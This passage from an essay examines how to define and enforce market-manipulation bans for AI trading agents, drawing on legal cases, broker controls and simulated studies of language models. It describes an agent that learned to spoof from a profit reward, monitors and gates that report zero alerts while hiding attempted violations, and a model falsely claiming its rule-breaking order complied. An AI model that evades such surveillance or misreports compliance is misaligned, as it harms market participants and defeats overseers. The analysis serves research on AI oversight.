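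Declining to trade is harder to judge. Suppose a customer holds the contract from trade B, and the agent works out that the shares are slightly overpriced. The agent could make $1,000 by selling some before the close, but this would lower the closing price by two cents and reduce the contract's value by $2,000. Anyone holding the contract would therefore not sell. The price would stay too high because of the same contract that motivates trade B, yet it would be strange to call someone a manipulator for doing nothing. An agent whose reward leaves out the contract would sell, leaving its customer $1,000 poorer.

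The five-step check handles this case better because it examines only orders the agent plans to send. Under it, an agent may hold back because of an outside position but may not push the price because of one. But holding back isn't always innocent. KeySpan, which supplied electricity capacity in New York, had a swap that gained when the capacity price rose, and it kept its own bids high. In 2008, staff at the federal energy regulator found that this wasn't manipulation because it was neither fraudulent nor uneconomic. The Justice Department treated the arrangement as a restraint of trade, and KeySpan gave up $12 million. The stand-alone test would also have cleared KeySpan, because a seller that large can profit from high bids even without a swap.

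### Hidden positions, honest losses and late explanations

The check misses any benefit that does not come from a position listed in step 1. Ledgerwood and Carpenter acknowledge that a trader may hold privately bought contracts that outsiders cannot see. Some benefits have no market value, such as a better reputation, or go to somebody else. Koch wanted his clients to see better account statements, and the jury thought Mulheren was doing Boesky a favour. An agent whose customer keeps the contract at another firm would calculate *P* as zero and send the order. It could ask about any order that seems likely to lose money near a settlement time, but it would then question the fund in D as well, and a dishonest customer could lie.

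Honest traders also lose money, since about half of all trades in a fair market turn out badly and traders knowingly accept poor prices when they need cash at once. Ledgerwood and Carpenter therefore require the losses to be anomalous, meaning either one remarkable loss or a pattern that chance doesn't explain. They concede that this may look like swapping one vague standard for another, and suggest borrowing statistical tests from research on new share issues. The banks that sell such shares may legally support the price for a while. One study found that first-day returns bunched around zero with few large losses, and that this pattern had faded after four weeks, as expected if the banks bought at first and then stopped. A test like this needs many trades, so it won't help to judge a single attempt to push the price.

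The most awkward problem is that a trader can usually explain a loss afterwards. The condo owner might say that the first condo had hidden defects, that nobody could have predicted how one sale would affect the average, and that buying fifty more was a sensible response to falling prices. The last excuse is especially hard to answer because a successful manipulation creates the prices that make the later trades look sensible. Ledgerwood and Carpenter accept that trading data may not prove intent without emails or recordings.

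One advantage of an AI agent is that its developer can make it record its estimates before it sends an order, so it can't invent a reason later. It could still learn to make optimistic estimates if flagged orders reduce its reward, so someone should compare its estimates with the actual results. If results typically have a standard deviation of $20,000 per trade, and an agent expects to break even but loses $5,000 on average, it would take about 64 trades for the average loss to reach twice its standard error.

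Sometimes a manipulative trade shows no loss. The federal energy regulator accused Energy Transfer Partners of selling natural gas cheaply at a Houston hub between 2003 and 2005 to lower a published index, and the company settled for $30 million. Ledgerwood and Carpenter point out that as one seller's share of the trades in an index approaches 100 percent, its average price approaches the index, so its sales look fair when measured against that index. An agent that dominates a benchmark would need to compare its trades with some other price, and there may not be one.

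### Jane Street in India

A case against Jane Street, an American trading firm, involves all of these difficulties. On July 3, 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) barred the firm from the Indian market and accused it of manipulating Bank Nifty, an index of bank shares. Traders buy and sell options on the index, and the index's level on the day the options expire determines how much they pay. *Jane Street and the Expiry Day Trap* (Kansal, 2025) counts 18 expiry days between January 2023 and March 2025 on which SEBI says the firm distorted the index to benefit its options.

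On January 17, 2024, according to Mondaq, the firm bought bank shares and futures worth ₹4,370 crore before noon (a crore is ten million rupees). SEBI says this raised the index. National Herald's *Jane Street manipulated markets through complex trades on expiry days* reports that the firm sold aggressively later in the day and drove the index down. It lost about ₹61.6 crore on the shares and futures. But it also held options that gained when the index fell, and according to another Mondaq article, these made at least ₹735 crore. Options that pay when an index falls are cheaper while the index is high, so the morning's purchases would also have helped the firm acquire them.

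In Ledgerwood and Carpenter's terms, the share and futures trades are the trigger, the index is the nexus and the options are the target. If SEBI's account is right, the stand-alone test flags the trades easily, because the options earned about twelve times what the shares and futures lost.

Jane Street denies manipulation and has described its trading as index arbitrage, which means profiting from a gap between the price of the shares in an index and the price implied by the index's options. Suppose the shares cost 100 and a trader can use options to lock in a sale at 101 the same afternoon. The trader buys the shares and earns 1 wherever the index ends. If it ends at 97, the shares lose 3 and the options gain 4. Someone who looked only at the shares would see a losing trade that paid off through an outside position, even though the loss was part of an honest trade that brings the two prices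 back into line.

So neither the losses alone nor the firm's overall results show whether the trades were manipulative. Moneylife reports that the firm made ₹44,358 crore on index options over the whole period and lost ₹7,687 crore on shares and futures, for a net gain of ₹36,671 crore, or $4.3 billion according to Fortune (2025). A firm that hedged profitable options with shares would also tend to lose on the shares.

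The size of the profit makes pure arbitrage an unlikely explanation for that day. If the options had matched the shares and futures, the firm's profit would have come from the price gap between them. A net profit of at least ₹673 crore on ₹4,370 crore of purchases would require a gap of about 15 percent, which is hard to believe for an index and options on it that expire the same day. Most of the profit therefore probably came from options that the shares did not offset. The firm could still have been making an honest bet that bank shares would fall.

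SEBI also compared the price of each of the firm's trades with the last traded price and found that the firm's morning purchases consistently pushed prices up. Any trader in a hurry to buy a lot of shares, including an arbitrageur, would push prices up too, so the finding is evidence of price impact, not the "compelling evidence of manipulative intent" that Mondaq calls it.

The firm's lawyer told the Securities Appellate Tribunal in October 2026 that index stocks had risen while Jane Street was selling (Deccan Chronicle, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 2026). That isn't conclusive either, because they might have risen further without the sales. A month earlier, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* (Kochuveedan, 2026) reported the firm's argument that reviews by the National Stock Exchange and SEBI itself had cleared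 it. According to SEBI's *Interim Order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street Group*, the regulator formed a new team in December 2024 after noticing unusual volatility on expiry days, and that team reached a different preliminary view by February.

SEBI put the unlawful gains at ₹4,843 crore, about $570 million at the time. Jane Street deposited the money in escrow, which ended the trading ban under the terms in SEBI's *Update on the Jane Street Interim Order* (2025). A separate order to refrain from manipulation still applies. By early October 2026 the firm had not resumed trading in India. SEBI has also brought a similar case against two much smaller traders. The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026) says they allegedly used futures trades to distort the prices of less liquid stocks and make their options orders profitable.

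The dispute before the tribunal is still about evidence. Jane Street wants full order logs, including who was on the other side of its trades, but SEBI called the amount of data "absurd", according to VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026). SEBI says the counterparties are irrelevant because it doesn't accuse them of collusion. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reported on October 21 that the tribunal had heard both sides and would rule on the request later. SEBI told the tribunal that it was still investigating the trades themselves.

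## Can the ban simply list forbidden order patterns?

SEBI and Jane Street are still arguing about what the firm was trying to do. A pattern rule avoids that argument by forbidding a specified sequence of orders, whatever its purpose or effect. It is also the easiest ban to turn into a value for *M*, because a program can search a list of orders for a sequence.

### Spoofing with and without intent

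American regulators can pursue spoofing under either kind of rule. Under the federal statute, an order's legality depends on whether the trader planned to cancel it. Byrd points out in *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022) that the CFTC's guidance does not count reckless trading as spoofing. An agent that learned to spoof from a profit reward, without anyone intending it, might therefore not violate the statute.

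FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, adopted a different kind of rule in December 2016. The supplementary material to FINRA's *5210. Publication of Transactions and Quotations*, usually cited as Rule 5210.03, prohibits a "frequent pattern" of the following:

1. A party enters multiple limit orders on one side of the market, at various prices.
2. The level of supply and demand for the security then changes.
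3. The party enters one or more orders on the other side of the market, and these execute.
4. The party cancels the first set of orders.

The rule also covers a pattern in which a party posts an order between the best bid and the best offer, another trader joins at the new price, and the party then trades against that trader from the opposite side.

FINRA told its members in a notice that the rule has no express intent element. The sequence of events generally doesn't matter, and the orders can be spread over several exchanges. The second step requires only that supply and demand change after the orders appear, so FINRA doesn't have to prove that the orders caused the change.

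A developer could set *M* to 1 whenever an agent completes the pattern more than *n* times a month. The developer would have to choose *n*, since the rule doesn't define "frequent", and decide how many orders count as "multiple". But these choices are far easier than deciding what a program intended, and a cautious developer can pick low numbers.

The drawback is that honest trading can fit the description. Suppose a market maker bids for shares at $9.98, $9.97 and $9.96 and offers them at $10.02. Demand picks up, somebody buys at $10.02, and the market maker cancels its bids to post higher ones. This may match all of the listed facts, and an active market maker may do it many times a day.

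### Adding outside positions to the list

Rule 5210.03 doesn't cover trade B, where the trader buys shares before the close to raise the payout on a contract. Those orders all execute instead of being cancelled. Barr and co-authors argue for extending rules of this kind to trading with an outside position, with milder penalties because breaking such a rule doesn't prove a guilty mind.

As an illustration, a rule for trade B might list these facts:

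1. The trader holds a contract whose payout depends on a benchmark.
2. In the minutes that determine the benchmark, the trader's orders push it in the direction that raises the payout.
3. The trader accounts for more than a fifth of all trading in those minutes.
4. The first three facts occur together on at least three settlement days in a quarter.

This rule would catch the trader in B on the third occasion but not the fund in trade D, which places the same orders without holding a contract. Unlike the stand-alone test, the rule doesn't require estimating what the best order would have been without the contract.

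However, the rule could also catch Kyle and Viswanathan's honest trader, who replaces an expiring contract with shares bought at the close and gains nothing from a higher price. Exempting anyone who keeps the shares would solve this, but the rule would have to specify how long they must be kept.

Mistakes like this are a good reason for milder penalties. A jury convicted Phillips of a crime after finding that he had meant to deceive. A trader whose orders merely match a description may have done nothing wrong, so a prison sentence would be hard to justify. FINRA can censure or fine a firm, restrict its business or ban it from the industry. Because ordinary cases can take several years, it also created a faster procedure for Rule 5210.03, which lets it issue a permanent order for a firm to stop the trading or to stop giving market access to a client who does it. FINRA expects to use such orders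 only in extreme cases, after it has failed to resolve the matter with the firm.

A milder penalty can still deter people if regulators impose it more often. Suppose that whenever regulators catch trade B, they fine the trader and take away the contract's $30,000 gain, leaving the trader with the $5,000 loss on the shares. If they catch half of these trades, a fine of just over $20,000 makes the trade unprofitable on average. If they have to prove intent and succeed only one time in fifty, the fine must exceed $1.2 million. A developer who applies the rule in a simulator can catch every match, so taking away the contract's gain is enough without a fine.

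Congress has varied the required state of mind within a single statute. Alongside the spoofing ban, the Commodity Exchange Act forbids buying at more than the lowest available offer or selling at less than the highest available bid. The CFTC (2013) interprets this second ban as requiring no intent, though it says it wouldn't sue over a single accidental trade. The ban fits what the broker Anthony DiPlacido did in 1998, when he paid more than he had to in order to raise a settlement price, but Congress didn't pass it until 2010. Even this simple rule needed exceptions. The CFTC doesn't apply it to uncleared swaps, for example, because a trader may reasonably accept a worse price from a more reliable counterparty.

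A third ban in the statute covers intentional or reckless disregard for "orderly execution" during the closing period. The CFTC counts any period that determines a settlement price as a closing period, and it doesn't require a manipulative purpose. This ban might apply to the trader in B if they used futures instead of shares. But "orderly" is too vague to define a pattern, and the exchange operator CME objected that traders can't assess market conditions before every order when markets move in milliseconds. The ban also doesn't depend on whether the trader holds a contract, so it doesn't clearly separate B from D.

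A rule that depends on the contract can be enforced only by someone who can see the contract. Markets Media's *FINRA Taps AI to Stop Mini-Manipulation* (2018) reports that FINRA was using machine learning to look for traders who held options on a share and tried to move the share's price. A regulator with records of both markets can link the options to the share trades, but a broker may see only one or the other.

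### What brokers must check

Brokers must already run orders through gates, which are checks that can reject an order before it reaches the market. The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010, applies to any broker that trades on an exchange or gives customers access to one (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). The broker's controls must reject orders that exceed preset credit limits, have an unreasonable price or size, or appear to be duplicates. They must also block orders that break any pre-entry legal requirement, and send trade reports to surveillance staff immediately. The broker must review the system every year, and its chief executive must certify it.

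The broker must keep the controls under its "direct and exclusive control". It may assign some regulatory checks to a customer that is also a registered broker, but it keeps overall responsibility. A broker whose customers use agents built on OpenAI or Anthropic models therefore can't hand this duty to those companies. The SEC has proposed amending the Market Access Rule, but only to conform with its plan to rescind other trading rules, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026).

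Rule 5210.03 forbids firms to engage in the patterns or "facilitate" them, so brokers have another reason to watch their customers' agents. FINRA's *Manipulative Trading* lists Rule 5210 among the rules against manipulation and notes that firms must have procedures for reviewing trades.

A gate can stop an agent from trading with itself, because the second order shows that a match is coming. But the main pattern in Rule 5210.03 is complete only when the trader cancels the first set of orders, and a gate that refused cancellations would leave honest traders stuck with orders they no longer wanted. The broker can instead limit how much a customer displays at once, or search for the whole sequence afterwards.

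### Two language models under a pattern rule

*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested gates and pattern rules on two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, in 1,680 simulated sessions of twelve minutes each. Once a minute, the model received the order book, its own open orders and trades, and the reasons for any rejections, and replied with new orders. Its task was either to buy 40 lots (the simulator's unit of quantity) cheaply or to act as a market maker. In half of the sessions, the prompt included a one-sentence reminder about conduct.

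The researchers wrote four detection rules. Three of them partly resemble Rule 5210.03 and flag large or layered orders that the agent cancels mostly unfilled after trading on the opposite side. The fourth flags any trade in which the agent is both buyer and seller.

Neither model triggered an alert in the buying task. In market making, every alert came from the fourth rule and occurred when a new order matched one of the model's own earlier quotes. The table shows Sonnet's results. Its two-sided trades, the smaller of the amounts it bought and sold, measure how well it did its job.

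| Sonnet 5.5 as market maker | Sessions with an alert | Average two-sided trades |
|---|---|---|
| No gate, no reminder | 10 of 30 | 22.9 lots |
| No gate, reminder | 2 of 30 | 20.4 lots |
| Gate, no reminder | 0 of 30 | 18.1 lots |
| Gate, reminder | 0 of 30 | 18.7 lots |

The gate reduced Sonnet's two-sided trades by about 15 percent, averaged over both prompts. It rejected 89 orders, 63 of them because Sonnet was quoting at too many prices and only 16 because they would have matched Sonnet's own orders. A gate that blocked only self-trades would have prevented the same alerts, probably with a smaller loss of two-sided trades.

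The reminder helped Sonnet but not Haiku. Without a gate, Haiku traded with itself in only 3 of 240 sessions, so there was little to improve. The reminder still reduced its two-sided trades by 2.8 lots, or about a fifth. A developer would have to test such a sentence on each model.

Sonnet's self-trades probably weren't manipulation. FINRA generally treats unintentional self-trades as genuine trades, unlike the deliberate wash sales in Aggarwal and Wu's cases. But a firm must have procedures to prevent a pattern of self-trades from a single algorithm, so ten self-trades in thirty sessions would need attention.

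### Why zero alerts don't show compliance

The gate rejected any order that would have matched one of Sonnet's own, which reduced Sonnet's alerts to zero. Sonnet still tried to send such orders, so the lack of alerts doesn't show that the model had learned to behave differently. To see how the model behaves, a broker has to examine the rejected orders too.

Nandi and colleagues prove a more general version of this point. Suppose the best price normally has 10 lots available. The gate limits each side of an account's displayed orders to twice that amount, while one of the detection rules requires at least three times that amount:

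displayed quantity ≤ 2 × 10 = 20 lots < 3 × 10 = 30 lots

That rule can never produce an alert, so if a broker reported a year without such alerts, the result would reflect only its own settings, whatever the agent did. If displaying 20 lots is enough to mislead other traders, neither the gate nor the detector will stop it.

The small number of sessions is another problem. Sonnet completed nearly sixty market-making sessions without a gate, and none matched any of the three spoofing-like patterns. If the true rate were 5 percent, sixty independent sessions would still show no matches about one time in twenty. Some of the sessions shared price histories, so they provide less evidence than sixty independent ones would.

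The main weakness of pattern rules is that people and programs can find strategies that follow the letter of a rule but defeat its purpose. Sonnet refused in all 240 rounds in which Nandi and colleagues asked it to look for such strategies, but people can still use ordinary search software to look for them.

A cap on displayed quantity provides some protection even against strategies that no rule describes. In the simulator, the best strategies gained roughly 40 percent less from moving the price under the cap in the example. They gained at least about 60 percent less under a cap half as large, but that cap also prevented two honest market makers from doing most of their business. These comparisons are rough because the researchers chose the best results after seeing the scores. The gain also depended heavily on how the simulated price responded to displayed orders.

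### Training an agent to avoid a pattern

A developer can also use a pattern during training, so that the agent learns to avoid it instead of having a gate block its orders. Byrd tried this with spoofing in a simulated market of 1,000 slower traders and ten high-frequency traders who predicted prices from the balance of buy and sell orders in the book. Byrd added a trader programmed to spoof, recorded everyone's orders and divided them into sequences of twenty actions. About 3 percent of the 2.6 million sequences came from the spoofer.

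A neural network learned to recognise these sequences using only whether each action placed or cancelled an order and whether that order was to buy or sell. It scores each sequence from 0 to 1, with higher scores for sequences that resemble spoofing. It made 37 mistakes on more than half a million sequences that it had not trained on.

Byrd then trained an agent by Q-learning, rewarding it for profit after trading costs. Nobody told it to spoof, but it learned to, and its recent actions had an average score of 0.755. Byrd tried two ways of discouraging this. The first reduces the reward from a profitable sale according to the score:

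new reward = profit × (1 − score)

A profit of $1,000 with a score of 0.755 then counts as only $245.

The second method leaves the reward unchanged and intervenes before each action. The program adds each possible action to the agent's recent history, scores the result and multiplies the action's estimated value by (1 − score). The agent then chooses at random, favouring actions with higher adjusted values. Suppose a suspicious action has an estimated value of 3 and a score of 0.9, and an innocent one has a value of 1 and a score of 0. The adjustment lowers the suspicious action's value to 0.3, so the agent chooses it 33 percent of the time instead of 88 percent.

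| Agent | Average score | Agent's average daily profit | Average daily result of a high-frequency trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unable to cancel orders | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Trained for profit alone | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Reward reduced by score | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| Actions adjusted by score | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

Both methods reduced the score by at least nine-tenths and left the agent with about a third of its profit. Byrd concludes that the agent stayed profitable without learning to spoof, but defines spoofing as a high score from the recogniser. The other columns give some reason for doubt, because the retrained agents made about fifty times as much as the agent that couldn't cancel orders, and the high-frequency traders lost nearly fifty times as much. The agents may have found a much better honest strategy, since they had more kinds of orders to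 choose from. They may also have learned something close to spoofing that the recogniser didn't detect.

Byrd acknowledges that this kind of guidance can discourage only behaviour that the recogniser detects, and recommends using several recognisers together. A developer should also keep at least one of them out of training, because an agent that has learned to get low scores from a recogniser will do well when tested with the same recogniser.

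It would be much harder to train a recogniser for trade-based manipulation. Byrd knew which sequences were spoofing because they came from a trader programmed to spoof. People disagree about the correct label for trade A, where the trader buys on the exchanges and sells elsewhere at a higher price. B and D produce identical orders but have different labels, so if the training data contained equal numbers of each, a recogniser given only the orders could do no better than score both at 0.5.

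### False alarms

A rule can also flag honest traders. Nandi and colleagues trained a detector on seven measurements of a session, including how much of its displayed quantity the trader cancelled. It caught all 2,400 test sessions of strategies that had escaped the written rules. It also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a large, legitimate market maker that often replaced its quotes, but none of the 400 sessions by the other honest traders.

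A false-alarm rate of 15 percent is a serious problem if manipulation is rare. Suppose one in a thousand sessions by large market makers is manipulative, and the detector always catches it. A thousand sessions would then produce about 150 false alarms and one correct alert. Surveillance staff could investigate every alert, but a gate that acted on all of them would mostly punish honest market makers, whose quotes other people need in order to trade.

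Combining several detectors, as Byrd recommends, involves the same trade-off. When Nandi and colleagues required their search program to avoid the written rules, the trained detector and a third detector based on the ratio of orders to trades, it found no strategy that escaped all three. But together the three flagged 23 of the large market maker's 100 sessions. The trained detector had also learned from the same family of strategies that the program searched, so it might do worse against a different kind.

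### Applying the lists

The next table compares how Rule 5210.03 and the illustrative rule for outside positions treat the four test trades and Kyle and Viswanathan's honest trader. Each trader is assumed to repeat the trade often enough to meet either rule's frequency requirement.

| Trade | Rule 5210.03 | Rule for outside positions |
|---|---|---|
| A, buying on exchanges and selling elsewhere | allowed | allowed |
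| B, pushing up the close for a contract | allowed | forbidden |
| C, buying on good research | allowed | allowed |
| D, buying at the close because the fund needs shares | allowed | allowed |
| Replacing an expiring contract with shares at the close | allowed | forbidden, unless exempt |

Rule 5210.03 allows all of these trades because every order executes. The rule was written for spoofing, so a developer who used it as the whole definition of *M* would not ban trade-based manipulation. The rule for outside positions classifies B and D correctly, but only when someone knows about the contract.

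*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes a system that might narrow this gap. It has controls beside each trading model, further controls at each firm, regulators' own agents that look for suspicious patterns across firms, and independent auditors. The regulators' agents would be the best placed to connect a contract at one firm with share purchases at another. But they would receive anonymised data, so they could make that connection only if the data still showed that the two accounts belong to the same customer.

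To cover trade A, the list would need a different pattern, such as buying heavily on the exchanges and selling off-exchange at a higher price within the hour. Forbidding that would catch both a trader who had planned to mislead the buyers and one who bought for other reasons and then found a better price elsewhere. The SEC might accept that result, but anyone who considers trade A clever trading would leave the pattern off the list.

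## How should an agent be instructed while the definition is disputed?

A developer who must release an agent before the dispute ends can at least see where the four kinds of ban give different results. The table uses the but-for test for intent, the weighted limit on damage for effects, and the illustrative rule about outside positions for patterns.

| Trade | Intent | Effects | Stand-alone test | Pattern rule |
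|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, buying on exchanges and selling elsewhere | depends on the trader's plan | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
| B, pushing up the close for a contract | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| C, buying on good research | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| D, buying at the close because the fund needs shares | allowed | forbidden | allowed | allowed |

These versions of the bans don't differ on trades B and C. The developer still has to decide what the agent should do about A and D.

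### Acting on the disagreement

The most cautious policy is to forbid every trade that any of the bans forbids. The agent then can't make trades A, B or D, and the fund has to either break its promise to invest at the close or place the order by hand. The policy also gets stricter whenever somebody proposes another definition. If the developer adds a limit on any loss of liquidity, the agent can't trade on research either, and it has few trades left to make.

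The most permissive policy forbids only what every ban forbids, which here means trade B. This policy can forbid too little, because adding one narrow definition can leave nothing forbidden. Kyle and Viswanathan require damage to both price accuracy and liquidity, so adding their definition would allow trade B.

A majority vote among definitions would prevent one extreme definition from deciding the outcome, but the developer would have to choose which definitions to include. For example, the stand-alone test and this pattern rule both check for an outside position, so including them separately would count the same idea twice.

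It seems better to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the chance that a trade is harmful, *H* the harm if it is, and *B* the benefit lost if the agent refuses a harmless trade. The agent should refuse if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

The left side is the expected harm from allowing the trade, and the right side is the expected loss from forbidding it. Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy heavily just before the close, and the developer puts the chance that the customer holds a contract like the one in trade B at 0.3. If *H* is $25,000 and *B* is $5,000, the left side is $7,500 and the right side is $3,500, so the agent refuses. With these amounts, it should refuse whenever *p* is above *B* ÷ (*B* + *H*), which is one in six. But if the customer is a fund that would lose $50,000 by breaking its promise, the right side rises to $35,000 and the agent should place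 the order.

All three numbers are hard to estimate. A customer can claim that a refusal would cost $50,000, and an agent that believed every such claim would be easy to steer. The harm depends on the size of a contract that the agent may never see. If the contract might be large enough to make *H* $300,000, a chance of less than 2 percent is enough to justify refusing.

### When more evidence won't help

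The rule works best for disputes of fact. A customer either holds a contract or doesn't, and evidence about which is true changes *p*. If the developer learned that only one in a hundred such customers held one, the expected harm would fall to $250 and the agent should trade. Another question of fact is whether purchases of a certain share move its price more than sales do.

Disputes over what counts as harm are different because further study of the trade cannot show the developer which number to use. For Boesky's sale of shares to Gulf & Western, Yadlin might put *H* at zero while Fox and colleagues put it higher, even if they agreed on every fact. A developer could set *p* at 0.3 because three economists in ten agree with Fox and colleagues, but *p* would then measure how popular their opinion is.

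A developer could use confidence in a moral view as *p*, but *H* would still be hard to set because the views don't measure harm in the same units. Thel objects to misleading people about why someone is buying, while Kyle and Viswanathan look for less accurate prices and lower liquidity. To compare these harms, the developer has to decide how many dollars of lost liquidity are as bad as one misled investor, and that choice settles much of the dispute the calculation was supposed to leave open.

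The arithmetic is still useful as a check. If the agent should refuse a trade under every exchange rate that a reasonable person might pick, the developer can forbid the trade without settling the dispute. The developer can probably forbid Trade B on this basis, but not Trade A, because someone who considers Trade A clever trading sees nothing wrong with it.

### Asking a person

The agent can also refer a doubtful trade to a person, and the same numbers show when that is worth the expense. Without a review, the agent chooses whichever mistake has the smaller expected cost. In the example it refuses, at an expected cost of $3,500. A reviewer who always discovered the truth would save that amount, so the review is worth up to $3,500. When *p* is only 0.01, it is worth at most $250. The agent should therefore refer a trade if

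the smaller of *p* × *H* and (1 − *p*) × *B* > cost of the review

Kurshan and colleagues would limit an AI system's autonomy in high-risk, adversarial, client-facing or changing environments, for example by requiring human approval, and allow more autonomy in controlled in-house settings. Most of the conditions for limiting autonomy apply to a retail customer's trading agent, but requiring approval for every order would defeat the purpose of having an agent. Even reviewing one in a thousand of the nearly 30 million daily agent transactions at Robinhood, at five minutes each, would take 2,500 hours a day, or more than 300 people working full time.

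The agent should refer the trade to someone with no stake in it, such as the broker's compliance staff, and hold the order during the review. Brokers' approval screens go to the customer, and the trader in B would simply approve the trade. An order for today's close can't wait until tomorrow, so a slow review has the same effect as a refusal. A fund that often buys at the close could avoid this delay by showing the broker its promise to investors once, in advance.

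If the dispute is over harm, the reviewer can't settle it by discovering a hidden fact. But review still means that an accountable person makes the choice and records it, so the firm can treat the next similar trade the same way.

### Rules and standards

Courts develop vague laws in much the same way, one case at a time. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar and economist Louis Kaplow compares two kinds of law. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, settles what is forbidden before anyone acts. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves much of that decision to a court afterwards. Rules usually take more work to write, but standards take more work to apply, both for people deciding how to behave and for courts judging what they did. Kaplow concludes that rules suit conduct that happens often in similar circumstances, and standards suit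 conduct that is rare or varied.

Suppose a precise rule against manipulation costs $1 million to work out and almost nothing to apply, while a standard costs nothing to write but takes $50 of a lawyer's time to apply to each order. The rule is cheaper after 20,000 orders. If a language model can apply the standard for five cents an order, the rule becomes cheaper only after 20 million orders, which is still less than one day of agent transactions at Robinhood.

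This comparison leaves out the harm caused by mistakes. The instruction "Do not move a price to raise the payout on a contract" covers trade B in any market and at any hour. The pattern rule in the table applies only from the third settlement day in a quarter, so it doesn't cover trade B on the first two. Kaplow points out that rules don't have to be crude, since a lawmaker can add as much detail as a court would consider. But whoever writes the rule has to know which verdict the details should produce, and economists don't agree on the verdict for trade A.

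A standard postpones the decision about what counts as manipulation. For a human trader, that decision can wait until a court hears the case. An agent has to interpret the standard before its next order, so the developer has only left the decision to the model. People who misread a standard also tend to do so in different ways, while a million copies of one model may all make the same mistake.

### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

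In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compare this problem to one in contract law. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what each party must do in every situation. People leave gaps because they can't foresee everything, writing down every case would cost too much, or a court couldn't verify some of the facts. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. A developer who rewards profit may not have thought about closing prices, and even one who has can't measure how false a price is.

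Employment contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the example of a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot knocks it over, because the reward doesn't mention vases. A human worker would walk around the vase, knowing that the employer would object to breaking it and that other people would side with the employer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want to build AI systems that can fill gaps in their instructions using the same norms.

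The comparison also suggests changing the reward. Economists who study contracts have found that strong incentives for work an employer can measure draw effort away from work the employer can't, so weaker incentives are sometimes better. A developer could stop rewarding an agent for profit above, say, $2,000 a day. An agent that had already earned that much would gain nothing from trade B's $25,000. It would also gain nothing from unusually good research, so it would have less reason to do it, and that is a loss to the customer.

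But the vase is an easy case because nobody thinks the robot should break it. An agent that looked up the norms about trade A would find that people disagree. Shared norms can supply a term that the developer forgot to write down, but only if the community has agreed on it.

### Can models follow the rules they are given?

A model that can't follow a precise rule is unlikely to do well with a vague standard. In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested four language models as traders in a simulated market with fixed rules. The agent began each session with $100,000 and made three decisions a day for ten days. The prompt stated the rules, the price, and the agent's objective and holdings. Some settings barred the agent from selling shares on the day it bought them, or from trading once the price had moved more than 10 percent from the previous close. The simulated price jumped by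 about 15 percent on the fourth day and dropped by about as much on the seventh, so agents were likely to run into these limits.

A separate program checked every order and rejected any that broke a rule or that the agent couldn't afford. The orders did not move the price, so no agent could have made trade B. The experiment tested the simpler question of whether a model obeys a rule it has just read.

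| Model | Orders rejected | Sessions without any orders | Decisions that led to a trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.9% | 42.5% | 15.6% |
| Claude Fable | 11.5% | 10.7% | 38.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 18.9% | 17.2% | 26.2% |

The fourth model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, didn't complete enough sessions for comparable figures. Astra looks the most compliant because Luo and colleagues counted sessions without orders as having no rejections. Excluding those sessions, the rejection rates are roughly 15 percent for Astra, 13 percent for Claude Fable and 23 percent for Kimi. A developer who looked only at violations might choose a model that has few of them because it rarely trades.

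Some orders failed because the prompt left out a fact the agent needed, such as how many shares it had bought that day, but these omissions don't seem to explain many of the failures. In a smaller comparison where the agents had all the facts, the program still rejected 7.8 percent of Astra's orders and 12.3 percent of Claude Fable's.

Models can also state a rule correctly and then break it. In an earlier run, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote that a stock had risen 15.4 percent, "far exceeding the 10% daily band". It then tried to sell 900 shares at that price and claimed that the order complied with every rule.

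The trading style requested in the prompt may also matter. Astra's rejection rate was 14.6 percent when the prompt described an aggressive trader and 3.2 percent when it described a conservative one. The two groups faced different price paths, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. Brokers should still test what happens when a customer types "trade aggressively".

Luo and colleagues also asked the models to do the work of surveillance staff. Each model judged 900 trading records, half of which showed one of five kinds of manipulation. The models scored between 60.6 and 70.9 percent on F1, a measure that combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of manipulative records that the model finds. A simple statistical classifier trained on 900 other labelled records scored 89.2 percent.

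Marking the close, which means trading near the end of a period to influence its final price, was the closest of the five patterns to trade B. The models scored between 52.5 and 70.5 percent on it, and the classifier scored 100. This comparison favours the classifier, because the models received no labelled examples and weren't told where the period ended. The models' scores had been 8 to 18 points higher when account names revealed the traders' roles, a clue that real manipulators don't provide. A trained classifier is probably the better choice where people agree on the labels, but trade A has no agreed labels to train it on.

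In a third test, the models reviewed 256 orders from another model, half of which the checking program had rejected. Claude Fable wrongly approved 8 of the 128 bad orders when it saw the order, the rules and the trader's finances. When it also read the trader's explanation, it approved 19. With an added instruction to check the order explicitly, it approved 2, and it never turned down a good order. The other models showed no clear effect of this kind. A developer who uses one model to review another's doubtful trades should at least include the instruction to check. Precise limits belong in a gate, where a program can enforce them even if the model misunderstands them.

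### Training on reasons

Prompt instructions are a weak way to shape an agent's judgement, too. In Nandi and colleagues' simulations, a reminder about conduct reduced one model's alerts but not the other's. A developer who can train the model has more options. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them on older Claude models.

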